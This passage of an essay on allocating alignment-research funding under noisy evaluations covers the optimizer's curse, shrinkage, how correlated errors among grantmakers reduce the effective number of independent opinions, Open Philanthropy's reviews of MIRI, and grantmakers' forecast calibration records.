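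Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short general proof that, on average, the chosen option's score is at least as high as its merit, and usually higher. The chosen option scores at least as high as the option that is really best. The best option's score is correct on average, and its merit is at least as great as the chosen option's.

The disappointment is smaller when the options differ more, because luck then decides the ranking less often. Smith and Winkler underestimated how much disappointment remains, owing to a mistake in their simulation, and published corrected figures in 2007. When three options are spaced one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 they first reported, even though the top-scoring option is the best one 73% of the time. Alignment agendas are probably closer together than that. At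 a reliability of 0.2, the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of merit.

The curse doesn't by itself give a funder a reason to choose differently. If all the scores are equally noisy, the top-ranked agenda is still the best bet, though it is less promising than its score suggests. Under diminishing returns, the right split of funding depends on how much better that agenda is than the others.

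### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the funder would have expected of a typical option before evaluating it. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves every estimate towards the average of its class:

**expected merit = class mean + r × (estimate − class mean)**

If the class mean is 50 and r is 0.25, a proposal that scores 70 has an expected merit of 55. If r were 1, its expected merit would equal its score, and if r were 0, every proposal would have an expected merit of 50.

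The formula assumes that merit follows a bell curve within the class and that the funder knows the average merit. It also assumes that the funder's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, are independent of merit, and have the same spread for every agenda.

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) uses the same method. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request. He found that the donor should weight the class mean and the estimate by the inverse of their variances. If errors have three times the variance of merit, the class mean gets three times the weight of the estimate. This matches the formula above with r at 0.25.

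GiveWell illustrates the idea with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. The site's formula in effect gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site-wide average of 3.66 stars. A beer with one five-star review is therefore rated 3.78, while a beer with a hundred is rated 4.88.

A funder should check what its scores mean before shrinking them. The discussion in *how much do you believe your results* distinguishes two senses in which scores can be unbiased. In the first, proposals of a given merit receive the right score on average, and the scores still need shrinking. In the second, proposals with a given score have that merit on average, which means the evaluator has already allowed for her own errors, and shrinking the scores would correct for them twice. Grantmakers who have seen many promising proposals disappoint probably do some of this correction in their heads, but a funder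 can't assume they do the right amount.

### Dividing money among three agendas

Suppose a funder scores three agendas at 10, 6 and 2, and takes their average, 6, as the class mean. Their expected merits are 8, 6 and 4 if r = 0.5, and 6.8, 6 and 5.2 if r = 0.2.

The split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of an agenda's budget adds the same amount of good, and that amount is proportional to the agenda's merit. The good done by an extra dollar is then proportional to merit divided by the money already spent. The funder does best when an extra dollar is expected to do equal good in every agenda, so each agenda's share is proportional to its expected merit. Square-root returns diminish more slowly, with four times the money doing twice as much good, and the same reasoning makes each share proportional to the square of expected merit.

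| r | Expected merits | Shares, logarithmic returns | Shares, square-root returns | Shares, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 6, 2 | 56 / 33 / 11% | 71 / 26 / 3% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| 0.5 | 8, 6, 4 | 44 / 33 / 22% | 55 / 31 / 14% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| 0.2 | 6.8, 6, 5.2 | 38 / 33 / 29% | 42 / 33 / 25% | 100 / 0 / 0% |

The top row shows how a funder with perfect scores would divide the money, so the difference between that row and the others is the effect of noise. With logarithmic returns and r at 0.2, the second and third agendas receive 62% of the money. Diminishing returns alone would give them 44%, and noise accounts for the other 18 points. With square-root returns they receive 58%, half of it because of noise. With constant returns noise changes nothing, as Landsburg argued.

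If r is 0.2 and returns are logarithmic, a funder that ignores noise and divides its money according to the raw scores achieves only as much as one that loses 12% of its budget and divides the rest correctly. The next table makes the same comparison for an equal split, which ignores the scores.

| r | Logarithmic: raw scores | Logarithmic: equal split | Square-root: raw scores | Square-root: equal split |
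|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 15% | 0% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.6% | 14% | 1% |

At a reliability (r) of 0.2, the equal split is almost as good as the best possible one. Taking the scores literally is much worse, and for these three agendas it beats the equal split only when r is above about 0.5. Funding only the top-scoring agenda is worse still. With square-root returns and r at 0.2, it wastes the equivalent of 58% of the budget, compared with 29% if the scores were perfect.

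These shares apply to the total money each agenda receives from all donors. A small donor with the same opinions should usually still give to only one agenda, which may not be her favourite. Suppose r is 0.2, returns are logarithmic, and other donors have already given the three agendas $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. An extra dollar now does the most good in the third agenda, even though it has the lowest score, and this would remain true for the next $16 million. Coefficient supplies so much of the field's money that it has to consider the whole split, while an Anthropic employee with $1 million to give mostly needs to find the agenda that other donors have neglected.

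### Why equal splitting does well in the stock market

Investors have a longer record of acting on noisy estimates. In standard portfolio theory, they choose the mix of assets with the best trade-off between return and risk, but they have to estimate each asset's expected return, and how the assets move together, from past prices. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 models for choosing this mix on seven market datasets. None was consistently better than dividing the money equally among the available assets. The gain from optimising was smaller than the loss from errors in the estimates.

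An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how a small error can do so much damage. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their prices move almost exactly together. An investor who knew this would hold equal amounts. If she mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimal portfolio under the standard model puts 635% of her money into it, funded by a 535% bet against the other. An investor would need about 3,000 months of data for the basic model to beat an equal split of 25 American stock portfolios, but investors normally use 60 or 120.

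The result has held up fairly well. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023. More strategies than in the original study beat the equal split on particular datasets, but none beat it on every dataset and measure.

Alignment funders can't simply adopt the rule, because much of the damage in the stock market comes from extreme positions, and a funder can't bet against an agenda.

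DeMiguel and colleagues themselves found that models which forbid bets against an asset do much better than models which allow them. Stock prices also reflect what other investors think, so expected returns tend to be close together, but no similar mechanism makes alignment agendas close in merit. And investors dislike risk for its own sake, so they have a reason to diversify that a donor who maximises expected good doesn't.

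An equal split also depends on who draws up the list. Interpretability gets a fifth of the money if a funder counts it as one agenda among five, but half if the funder counts it as four agendas among eight. Estimation error doesn't always favour a longer list, either. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) treats this error as a reason to hold fewer assets, since each extra one adds quantities to estimate.

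A small difference between noisy estimates still shouldn't produce a large difference in funding. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) describes a proof that investors who guard against ever larger errors end up with an equal split. Shrinkage also gives an equal split at r = 0, where every agenda has the same expected merit, provided returns diminish equally for all of them.

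### Choosing the class average

Ben-Haim objects to shrinkage by asking where the probability distributions come from. GiveWell raises the same problem. A charity that treats children for worms could be grouped with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and nobody knows the average for any of these classes. Even BeerAdvocate has no formal justification for choosing ten imaginary reviews. GiveWell says the site once used a stronger correction, and its rankings changed dramatically when the correction was weakened.

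In the three-agenda example, a moderate mistake about the class mean matters little. With logarithmic returns and r at 0.2, lowering the mean from 6 to 3 changes the shares from 38/33/29% to 41/33/26%. But if the mean is 0, the expected merits become 2, 1.2 and 0.4, and the shares return to 56/33/11%, the same as if the scores were perfect. Noise justifies a more even split only if the average agenda is worth something. A funder that believes most alignment research achieves nothing should spread its money less evenly than one that thinks most of it helps a little.

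This assumes that each score is merit plus an error. But estimates of an agenda's value often multiply several guesses, such as the chance that its framing is right and the chance that the team succeeds. It then makes more sense to shrink the logarithms of the scores, which GiveWell also allows for. With r at 0.2 for the logarithms, the shares are 38/34/28%, and the class average no longer affects them because it multiplies every agenda's expected merit by the same amount. The drawback is that this version assumes no agenda is worthless.

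A funder can also estimate the average from the scores themselves, as in the three-agenda example, but that works better with hundreds of proposals than with three agendas.

### When some scores are noisier than others

If some agendas' scores are noisier than others', shrinking scores toward the class mean can change the ranking, so shrinkage can matter even with constant returns. Suppose the class mean is 6. An agenda that scores 10 with a reliability of 0.2 has an expected merit of 6.8. One that scores 8 with a reliability of 0.6 has an expected merit of 7.2, so it should come first.

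The survey by O'Brien and colleagues contains a likely example of noise affecting a ranking. Three raters gave forecasting emergent abilities an average of 5 for importance, the maximum, while nine gave monitoring AI agents an average of 4.67. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2, the average of three has a reliability of 0.43 and the average of nine has 0.69. If a typical area scores 4, shrinking each average toward 4 according to its reliability gives 4.43 for forecasting and 4.46 for monitoring. This reverses their order, though the gap is trivial.

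*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate amount of shrinkage for each experiment. In simulations and in tests at Meta, this method removed more bias than existing ones, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. Meta runs enough experiments to learn how much to shrink, but an alignment funder would have to guess. It would probably shrink its estimates of new agendas most, because fewer people have evaluated them. That is correct on average, but it puts an excellent unfamiliar agenda at a disadvantage. Asking more people to evaluate such an agenda is a better response than ignoring the noise.

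### Biases that survive shrinkage

Shrinkage corrects for errors that differ between evaluators, but not for a bias they share. Suppose the 10 in the three-agenda example includes 4 points of bias that every evaluator in the funder's circle shares. With one evaluator and a reliability r of 0.2, only 0.8 of those points remain in the shrunken estimate, if the class mean stays at 6. If the funder averages the ratings of 16 people from the same circle, the average appears to have a reliability of 0.8, and 3.2 points remain. The funder then moves money back towards the agenda that its circle overrates.

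## Shared bias and how many independent opinions a funder really has

A funder that doubts its own judgment will often ask for more opinions. How much each one helps depends on the error correlation, ρ, which measures how far two evaluators err in the same direction on the same proposals. At ρ = 0 their errors are unrelated and each new opinion helps, while at ρ = 1 they make exactly the same mistakes. Evaluators who all learned the subject in the same place may share so many errors that a tenth opinion adds almost nothing.

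### The effective number of evaluators

Suppose a funder averages the scores of n equally good evaluators. Each one's errors have a variance of σ², and any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

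**error variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n**

If the evaluators were fully independent, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The effective number of evaluators is how many independent ones would be as accurate as the actual group:

**effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]**

This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many people the funder asks. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived similar limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found them remarkably low.

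| ρ | 3 evaluators | 10 evaluators | 100 evaluators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When the correlation between advisers' errors is ρ = 0.6, ten advisers give a funder about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. If each adviser's errors have a variance of 1, averaging ten advisers' scores reduces the variance to 0.64. Adding ten more advisers from the same circle reduces it only to 0.62.

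Adding one outsider can reduce the error much more. Suppose her errors have twice the variance of an adviser's, because she knows the subject less well, but are unrelated to theirs. The best combination weights her score and the advisers' average by the inverse of their error variances, which gives her 24% of the weight. The error variance then falls from 0.64 to 1/(1/0.64 + 1/2), or about 0.48. Even if she gets only one vote in eleven, it falls to 0.55. Her errors would need a variance of about 20 before adding her helped no more than adding ten insiders.

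But this depends on her really being an outsider. If her errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each adviser's, even the best weighting reduces the variance only to 0.61.

In the earlier example of a proposal to monitor activations, the shared bias was 12 points, the investigator's own bias 5 and the noise 3. If errors of those sizes are typical across proposals, shared bias accounts for 144/(144 + 25 + 9) of the error variance. That makes ρ about 0.8, and a hundred colleagues would be worth about 1.2 independent evaluators.

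### Page's diversity prediction theorem

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, is known for arguing that diverse groups make better predictions. His slides on the subject include the diversity prediction theorem:

**squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity**

Diversity here means the variance of the individual scores around their average. The theorem is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of scores. It implies that the squared error of the average is never greater than the average squared error of the individual scores. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) notes that the average keeps this advantage under many other measures of distance from the truth.

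Suppose three evaluators score a proposal whose true merit is 50:

| Scores | Average score | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56, 62, 68 | 62 | 168 | 24 | 144 |
| 38, 62, 68 | 56 | 204 | 168 | 36 |
| 92, 62, 68 | 74 | 744 | 168 | 576 |

In the second row, the funder replaces its most accurate evaluator with one who errs by twice as much, but in the opposite direction from the others. The average becomes much more accurate. In the third row, the new evaluator errs in the same direction as the others, but by more. Diversity is the same as in the second row, but the average is far worse.

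*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this criticism in general terms. Average error and diversity depend on the same scores, so a funder can't increase diversity and assume average error will stay the same. In the paper's example, diversity more than triples and the squared error of the average rises more than fortyfold. The paper also criticises a lecture in which Page suggested that a badly mistaken crowd must lack diversity, but acknowledges that he has warned elsewhere against simply choosing the most diverse group.

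In practice, a funder can't use the theorem to find out how wrong its advisers are. It can calculate the diversity of their scores, but it would need to know the proposal's true merit to calculate their average error.

### How funders come to make the same mistakes

Evaluators who look at the same things tend to make the same errors. In *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, Hong, Page and Riolo (2012) simulated people who predicted whether an outcome would be good or bad from a few of its many attributes. In some runs they learned alone, and in others they could copy someone more successful. Some runs rewarded them just for being right, while others gave them a larger reward for being right when most people were wrong.

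When members copied others, the group's majority prediction became less accurate. The most accurate groups had members who learned alone and earned more for being right when others were wrong, even though those members were individually the least accurate. Alignment grantmakers are more like the copying groups, since many of them learned the subject in the same few programmes and read the same forums. They also rarely find out who was right, so they may copy whoever has the best reputation.

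Two grantmakers can make the same mistake without copying each other. In *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987), experts' opinions are not independent because the experts share information. In alignment funding, that could happen when two grantmakers consult the same referee or adviser. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* reports that Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped review applications to a grant round run by the Future of Life Institute.

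A funder's procedures can also spread opinions. According to a discussion of *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders can read each other's notes while they evaluate applications. The fund also lets some people make "speculation grants" before the main round, and these people have an incentive to predict what the recommenders will favour. In the simulation, the more accurate groups had almost the opposite incentive.

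Funders also learn from each other's decisions. Some applicants say funders ask why nobody else has funded them. The question is reasonable, but it can start an information cascade, in which people follow earlier decisions and ignore their own judgment.

Suppose half of all projects deserve funding, and each funder's own judgment is right 70% of the time. Two funders independently judge a project to be bad and decline it. A third judges it to be good, but her one favourable opinion doesn't outweigh two unfavourable ones, so she declines too. The fourth funder realises that the third would have declined whatever she thought of the project, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is every funder after him.

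Ten refusals then reflect only two opinions. A project that two funders independently judged to be bad still has a 16% chance of deserving money. If ten funders had independently judged it to be bad, the chance would be about 1 in 5,000. An eleventh funder who treats the refusals as ten separate opinions will be much too confident that the project is bad. This is less of a problem if the earlier funders explain their decisions, because she can check whether she agrees with their reasons.

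### Open Philanthropy's evaluations of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) consulted an unusually large number of people about the alignment agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI was working mainly on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how a highly reliable reasoner would work. One problem was how such a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

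Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for about five of its best recent results and arranged the following reviews:

| Reviewers | What they reviewed | What they helped to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei | Four of the results, with two advisers on each | Progress and relevance |
| Seven computer science professors and a graduate student | The same four results, with one or two reviewers on each | Progress |
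| Daniel Dewey, a programme officer | The whole agenda, for about 100 hours | Mainly relevance |
| Dewey and Christiano | The fifth result, "logical induction", which was still confidential | Not specified |

The advisers and staff then spent a day discussing their impressions.

Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper impressed its reviewer. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000 for one year.

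About fifteen people took part, but the outside academics helped to judge only MIRI's technical progress. The four advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff judged whether the agenda mattered. All four advisers had also just written a paper together, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant. It framed safety quite differently from MIRI, as a set of practical problems in machine learning.

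If the four advisers' errors had a correlation of 0.6, together they gave only as much information as 1.4 independent evaluators. Nobody measured the correlation, though, and the advisers disagreed to some extent. Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the negative reviews were weak evidence against its work. But an organisation with poor results would also have good reason to predict the same thing.

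Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than nothing partly because it was uncertain about its own technical assessment and saw value in having researchers who thought about the problem differently. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem and compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It said the increase was largely due to one machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers thought highly of them. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research.

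The annual amount rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million, three quarters of the way to the sum Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. The review was only part of the reason for the increase. Open Philanthropy had made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It also said it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant based on one such review alone.

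Giving so much weight to one reviewer is reasonable if her errors are unrelated to those of the existing advisers. But one of those advisers had vouched for her, so she was not entirely independent of them. An enthusiastic reviewer's credentials also matter less if the funder has been looking for someone enthusiastic. With enough reviewers, someone is likely to be very positive about almost any agenda, just as the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

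The review made Open Philanthropy more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, and it wasn't persuaded that the work was probably valuable. One well-qualified enthusiast's opinion is better evidence that research might prove extremely valuable than that it will probably succeed. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years in 2019, it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before.

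The advisers' main worry was that deep learning would become the dominant approach to AI and that the agenda would then be of little use. Deep learning did become dominant, but that doesn't settle whether they were right about the agenda's usefulness.

### What alignment researchers expect each other to think

People share a framing more easily when everyone knows which one is popular. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a survey by AE Studio, a company that does alignment research. About 125 alignment researchers rated how promising various research directions were, then predicted how the community would rate them.

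The researchers were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical work on current kinds of model, such as reducing deception, and then by approaches that would have AI solve the alignment problem. They rated theoretical approaches lowest. They predicted the community's ratings very accurately.

They still doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well, and generally thought alignment research was not on track to solve the problem. Berg and colleagues suspect evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer tangible, prestigious results in the short term.

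These results don't show that alignment researchers share a bias, because people could also predict the community's ratings if it were right, or if its members disagreed a great deal around a familiar average. Experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey disagreed strongly about feature and circuit analysis, which suggests plenty of disagreement behind the averages. The accurate predictions do show that a researcher or grantmaker who wanted to please her peers would know which agendas to choose.

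The doubts about coverage are better evidence of a gap, because researchers have little incentive to say that their own field is missing something. But these doubts don't show what is missing, and people working on an unsolved problem may always feel that they need more approaches. AE Studio pursues neglected approaches itself, so the finding supports its agenda. It recruited almost all the respondents through a post on the forum LessWrong, so they may not represent the whole field.

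The researchers misjudged each other's views on some other subjects. Most of them did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought the community did. They also wrongly expected their peers to see alignment and capabilities research as incompatible. Grantmakers who defer to what they think the community believes could therefore all make the same mistake, by acting on a belief that few people in the community hold.

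### Agreement among people who are right

Experts may also agree because they are right, so correlated opinions don't necessarily mean correlated errors. When two doctors make the same diagnosis, it is usually because the patient has that disease. If alignment researchers favour evaluations because evaluations are the most useful work, a funder that looks for dissenters will mostly get worse advice.

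Evidence on score reliability helps to limit how large ρ, the correlation between evaluators' errors, could be. Two evaluators' scores can agree because both recognise merit or because they share a bias. If the bias is unrelated to merit, ρ can't be higher than the correlation between their scores, which is about 0.2 for peer reviewers who score independently. Even if none of that agreement reflected merit, ρ would be only 0.2, and a large group would be worth up to five independent evaluators. If half of it reflected merit, ρ would be 0.11 and the limit would be nine.

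A ρ of 0.6 is therefore too high for people who score separately and disagree as much as peer reviewers do, but it is more plausible for people who have discussed a proposal. After discussion, the members of each mock NIH panel agreed with each other but not with the other panels, so little of their agreement can have come from recognising merit. If we treat that agreement (0.67) as an error correlation, ten panel members are equivalent to about 1.4 independent reviewers. Before discussion, when agreement was 0.08, they were equivalent to at least 5.8.

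This limit on ρ doesn't hold if the bias is related to merit. Suppose a circle systematically underrates the best unconventional work. Its members' scores could agree only slightly while their errors agree closely, because their bias cancels part of the merit they recognise.

In the MIRI case, the outside academics and the advisers came from different circles, and most of both groups found the papers unimpressive, so their agreement about technical quality is fairly good evidence. The advisers' agreement about relevance is weaker evidence because nobody outside their circle had to judge it.

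To measure ρ directly, a funder would need to record several evaluators' scores before they discussed the projects, wait to see how the projects turned out, and check whether the evaluators had erred in the same direction on the same projects. It would have to follow rejected projects too, since a bias against good work is hard to detect among the grants it made. For many alignment agendas, the results would come too late.

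A quicker method is to have two groups with different training score the same proposals. Suppose the scores of two members of the first group typically correlate at 0.4, and those of two members of the second group, who know less about the subject, correlate at 0.1. If merit explained all the agreement, scores from members of different groups would correlate at √(0.4 × 0.1), or 0.2. A clearly lower correlation would suggest that the members of at least one group share a bias. A correlation of 0.2 would be reassuring, but it wouldn't rule out a bias common to both groups.

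### Remedies inside one organisation

A funder can make its evaluators more independent without giving anyone else control of its money. The easiest way is to have them write down scores before they discuss a proposal. *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that independent errors are more likely to fall on both sides of the truth, so averaging cancels some of them. At Coefficient, the colleague who approves a grant normally starts from the investigator's write-up. If she read and scored the proposal before seeing the write-up, the same two people would provide more information, though this would take some of her time.

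Discussion is still useful, because one evaluator may know an important fact that the others don't. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* questions the common assumption that a group can be accurate only if its members are statistically independent. A funder can keep the scores from before and after discussion, and ask evaluators to explain large changes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's software shows recommenders where they disagree most, which helps them decide what to discuss. Talking about those disagreements seems a better use of a meeting than going over applications that everyone already likes.

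Reviewers from outside the field can help even if they know much less about it, as the earlier calculation showed. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people qualified to review MIRI's work, and found only one outside reviewer for one of the papers. It might have been easier to find people to judge the agenda's assumptions. A security engineer can have a useful opinion about whether a problem will arise in practice without being able to follow a proof that addresses it. Outsiders can still share a bias, such as expecting AI progress to be slow, so recruiting ten of them from one profession would repeat the original problem.

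Some applicants want AI safety funders to publish formal criteria and score every grant against them. They argue that grantmakers who rely on intuition may favour the kind of work they used to do, and that nobody can criticise criteria that exist only in a grantmaker's head. Grantmakers have replied that applicants would game explicit targets and that good estimates of cost-effectiveness are very hard to make. Both objections still leave room for a rubric that grantmakers can overrule if they explain why.

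A rubric has another drawback, which is that it makes every evaluator look at the same things. It could therefore reduce each person's noise while making the remaining errors more alike. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it cuts the variance of one evaluator's errors from 1 to 0.7 but raises ρ from 0.2 to 0.5:

| Evaluators | Error variance without the rubric | Error variance with the rubric |
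|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

With these numbers, the rubric helps a funder that relies on one investigator and harms one that averages five opinions. Much alignment money depends on very few evaluators, so the case for a rubric is stronger in alignment funding than at a science agency with large panels. A funder with several evaluators could ask each to write their own criteria, which would show applicants what each evaluator values without making all the evaluators value the same things.

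AI models could provide many more opinions at little cost. Asking one model, like asking one person, the same question a hundred times leaves its bias unchanged. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, but they are trained on much of the same text, so their errors are probably correlated too. If that correlation, ρ, were 0.6, a hundred models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent evaluators.

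An AI reviewer could still be useful if its errors were unrelated to those of the funder's staff. That is doubtful for alignment, because much of a model's training data on the subject comes from the same papers and forums that shaped the grantmakers' views. A funder could test this by having several models score old proposals for which it still has separate scores from staff and outside reviewers. If the models' scores were much closer to the staff's than the outside reviewers' scores were, adding the models would probably do little to correct the staff's shared bias.

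## What calibration records show about grantmakers' forecasts

Comparing evaluators shows how much they disagree, but not which of them is right. A funder can learn more by having its grantmakers write down predictions about their grants and check them later. According to *Internal Forecasts*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began doing this in early 2016, and it published the results in 2022. Its staff were good at judging how confident to be, but much less good at predicting which events would happen.

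### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster has good calibration if the things she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. She has good discrimination if she gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The Brier score measures both at once. It counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

**Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²**

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The score can be split into three parts:

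**Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty**

Calculating calibration error and discrimination starts with sorting the predictions into groups by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and the share of that group that came true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate, b, which is the share of all the predictions that came true. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), which doesn't depend on the forecaster and equals 0.25 when half the events happen.

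Suppose a funder makes ten grants and five of them succeed. Ada gave every grant a 50% chance. Ben gave five grants an 80% chance, and four of those succeeded; he gave the other five a 20% chance, and one succeeded. Cora sorted the grants as Ben did, but gave the first group a 100% chance and the second a 0% chance.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
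|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (50% for every grant) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Cora (100% or 0%) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Ada's calibration is perfect, but she can't tell good grants from bad. If the funder could afford only five of the ten and relied on her, it would have to pick at random and could expect 2.5 successes. Choosing Ben's five favourites would give it four successes, and so would choosing Cora's, since overconfidence doesn't change her ranking. But a funder that divided its money among the ten according to the forecasts would do worse with Cora than with Ben, because it would give nothing to the grants she had written off, including one that succeeded.

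Calibration is easier to improve than discrimination, which probably depends more on knowing the subject. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that untrained people might be right only 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, and that a few hours of practice on factual questions with known answers can correct much of this overconfidence. One training company claims that 80% of its trainees reach perfect calibration, though only on trivia. Shell trained its geologists on old exploration files with the results removed, and they reportedly became well calibrated about which sites would produce oil.

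### Open Philanthropy's 2022 review

Open Philanthropy's grant write-up form had an optional section where investigators could make predictions, each with a probability and a date. The investigator later marked them true or false, usually when the grant came up for renewal. Prieto (2022) reports in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, typically three to eight per write-up. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

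| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

The staff were fairly well calibrated, except when they were nearly certain. Only five of the eight events they rated more than 90% likely happened. Eight is a small sample, but if each event had a 95% chance of happening, the probability of three or more not happening would be less than 1%. The overconfidence is therefore probably real, though it affects only about 1% of the predictions. Predictions of exactly 90% are in the row above, where the results were much better.

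The overall Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Prieto's slides for a workshop that June, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), give the three parts:

**0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217**

Calibration error was close to zero. Discrimination was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, so the forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in outcomes. In a quarter of the organisation's focus areas, the forecasts did no better than a constant forecast of 50%.

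Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150. Both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's investigators and, unlike them, could revise their forecasts as news came in, so the scores are only loosely comparable.

Luke Muehlhauser, who started the forecasting work, suspected that discrimination was low because investigators produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes. More time might help, but Prieto was unsure the improvement would justify the extra time. Muehlhauser's explanation is plausible, although an investigator making a quick forecast has usually just spent weeks studying the grantee. The choice of questions could also explain the low discrimination. If investigators mainly write predictions about things they are unsure of, even a very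 good forecaster will give many answers near 50%.

Longer-range predictions were no less accurate than shorter-range ones, but about three quarters of all predictions were for less than three years ahead, and investigators may have avoided distant questions that seemed hopeless. Accuracy also didn't improve over the years, which is disappointing because one reason for keeping the record was to help staff improve.

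The results may make the staff look somewhat more accurate than they were. The person who made a prediction usually also judged whether it had come true, and some predictions were vague enough to be scored generously. Staff had left 45% of the predictions that had come due unscored. Most of those were waiting for a renewal decision, while others were too vague or would have taken too long to check. Prieto warned that the unscored predictions may differ from the rest. He also formed his hypotheses after looking at the data.

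The published figures combine forecasts across every cause that Open Philanthropy funded, including hen welfare and vaccines, so they don't show whether its AI grantmakers predicted better or worse than their colleagues.

### What has happened since

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published another review. More than a thousand of the predictions still open in March 2022 should have come due by now, so it probably has a much larger record than the one it reported. It says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants. Its Forecasting Fund, which supported forecasting work elsewhere, has been inactive since March 2026.

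The nearest thing to a follow-up comes from another funder, GiveWell, whose *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had a result. GiveWell's researchers were slightly overconfident in both directions. Events they thought unlikely happened a little more often than they expected (25% of the time for forecasts averaging 17%), and events they thought likely happened a little less often. They also underestimated how long things would take.

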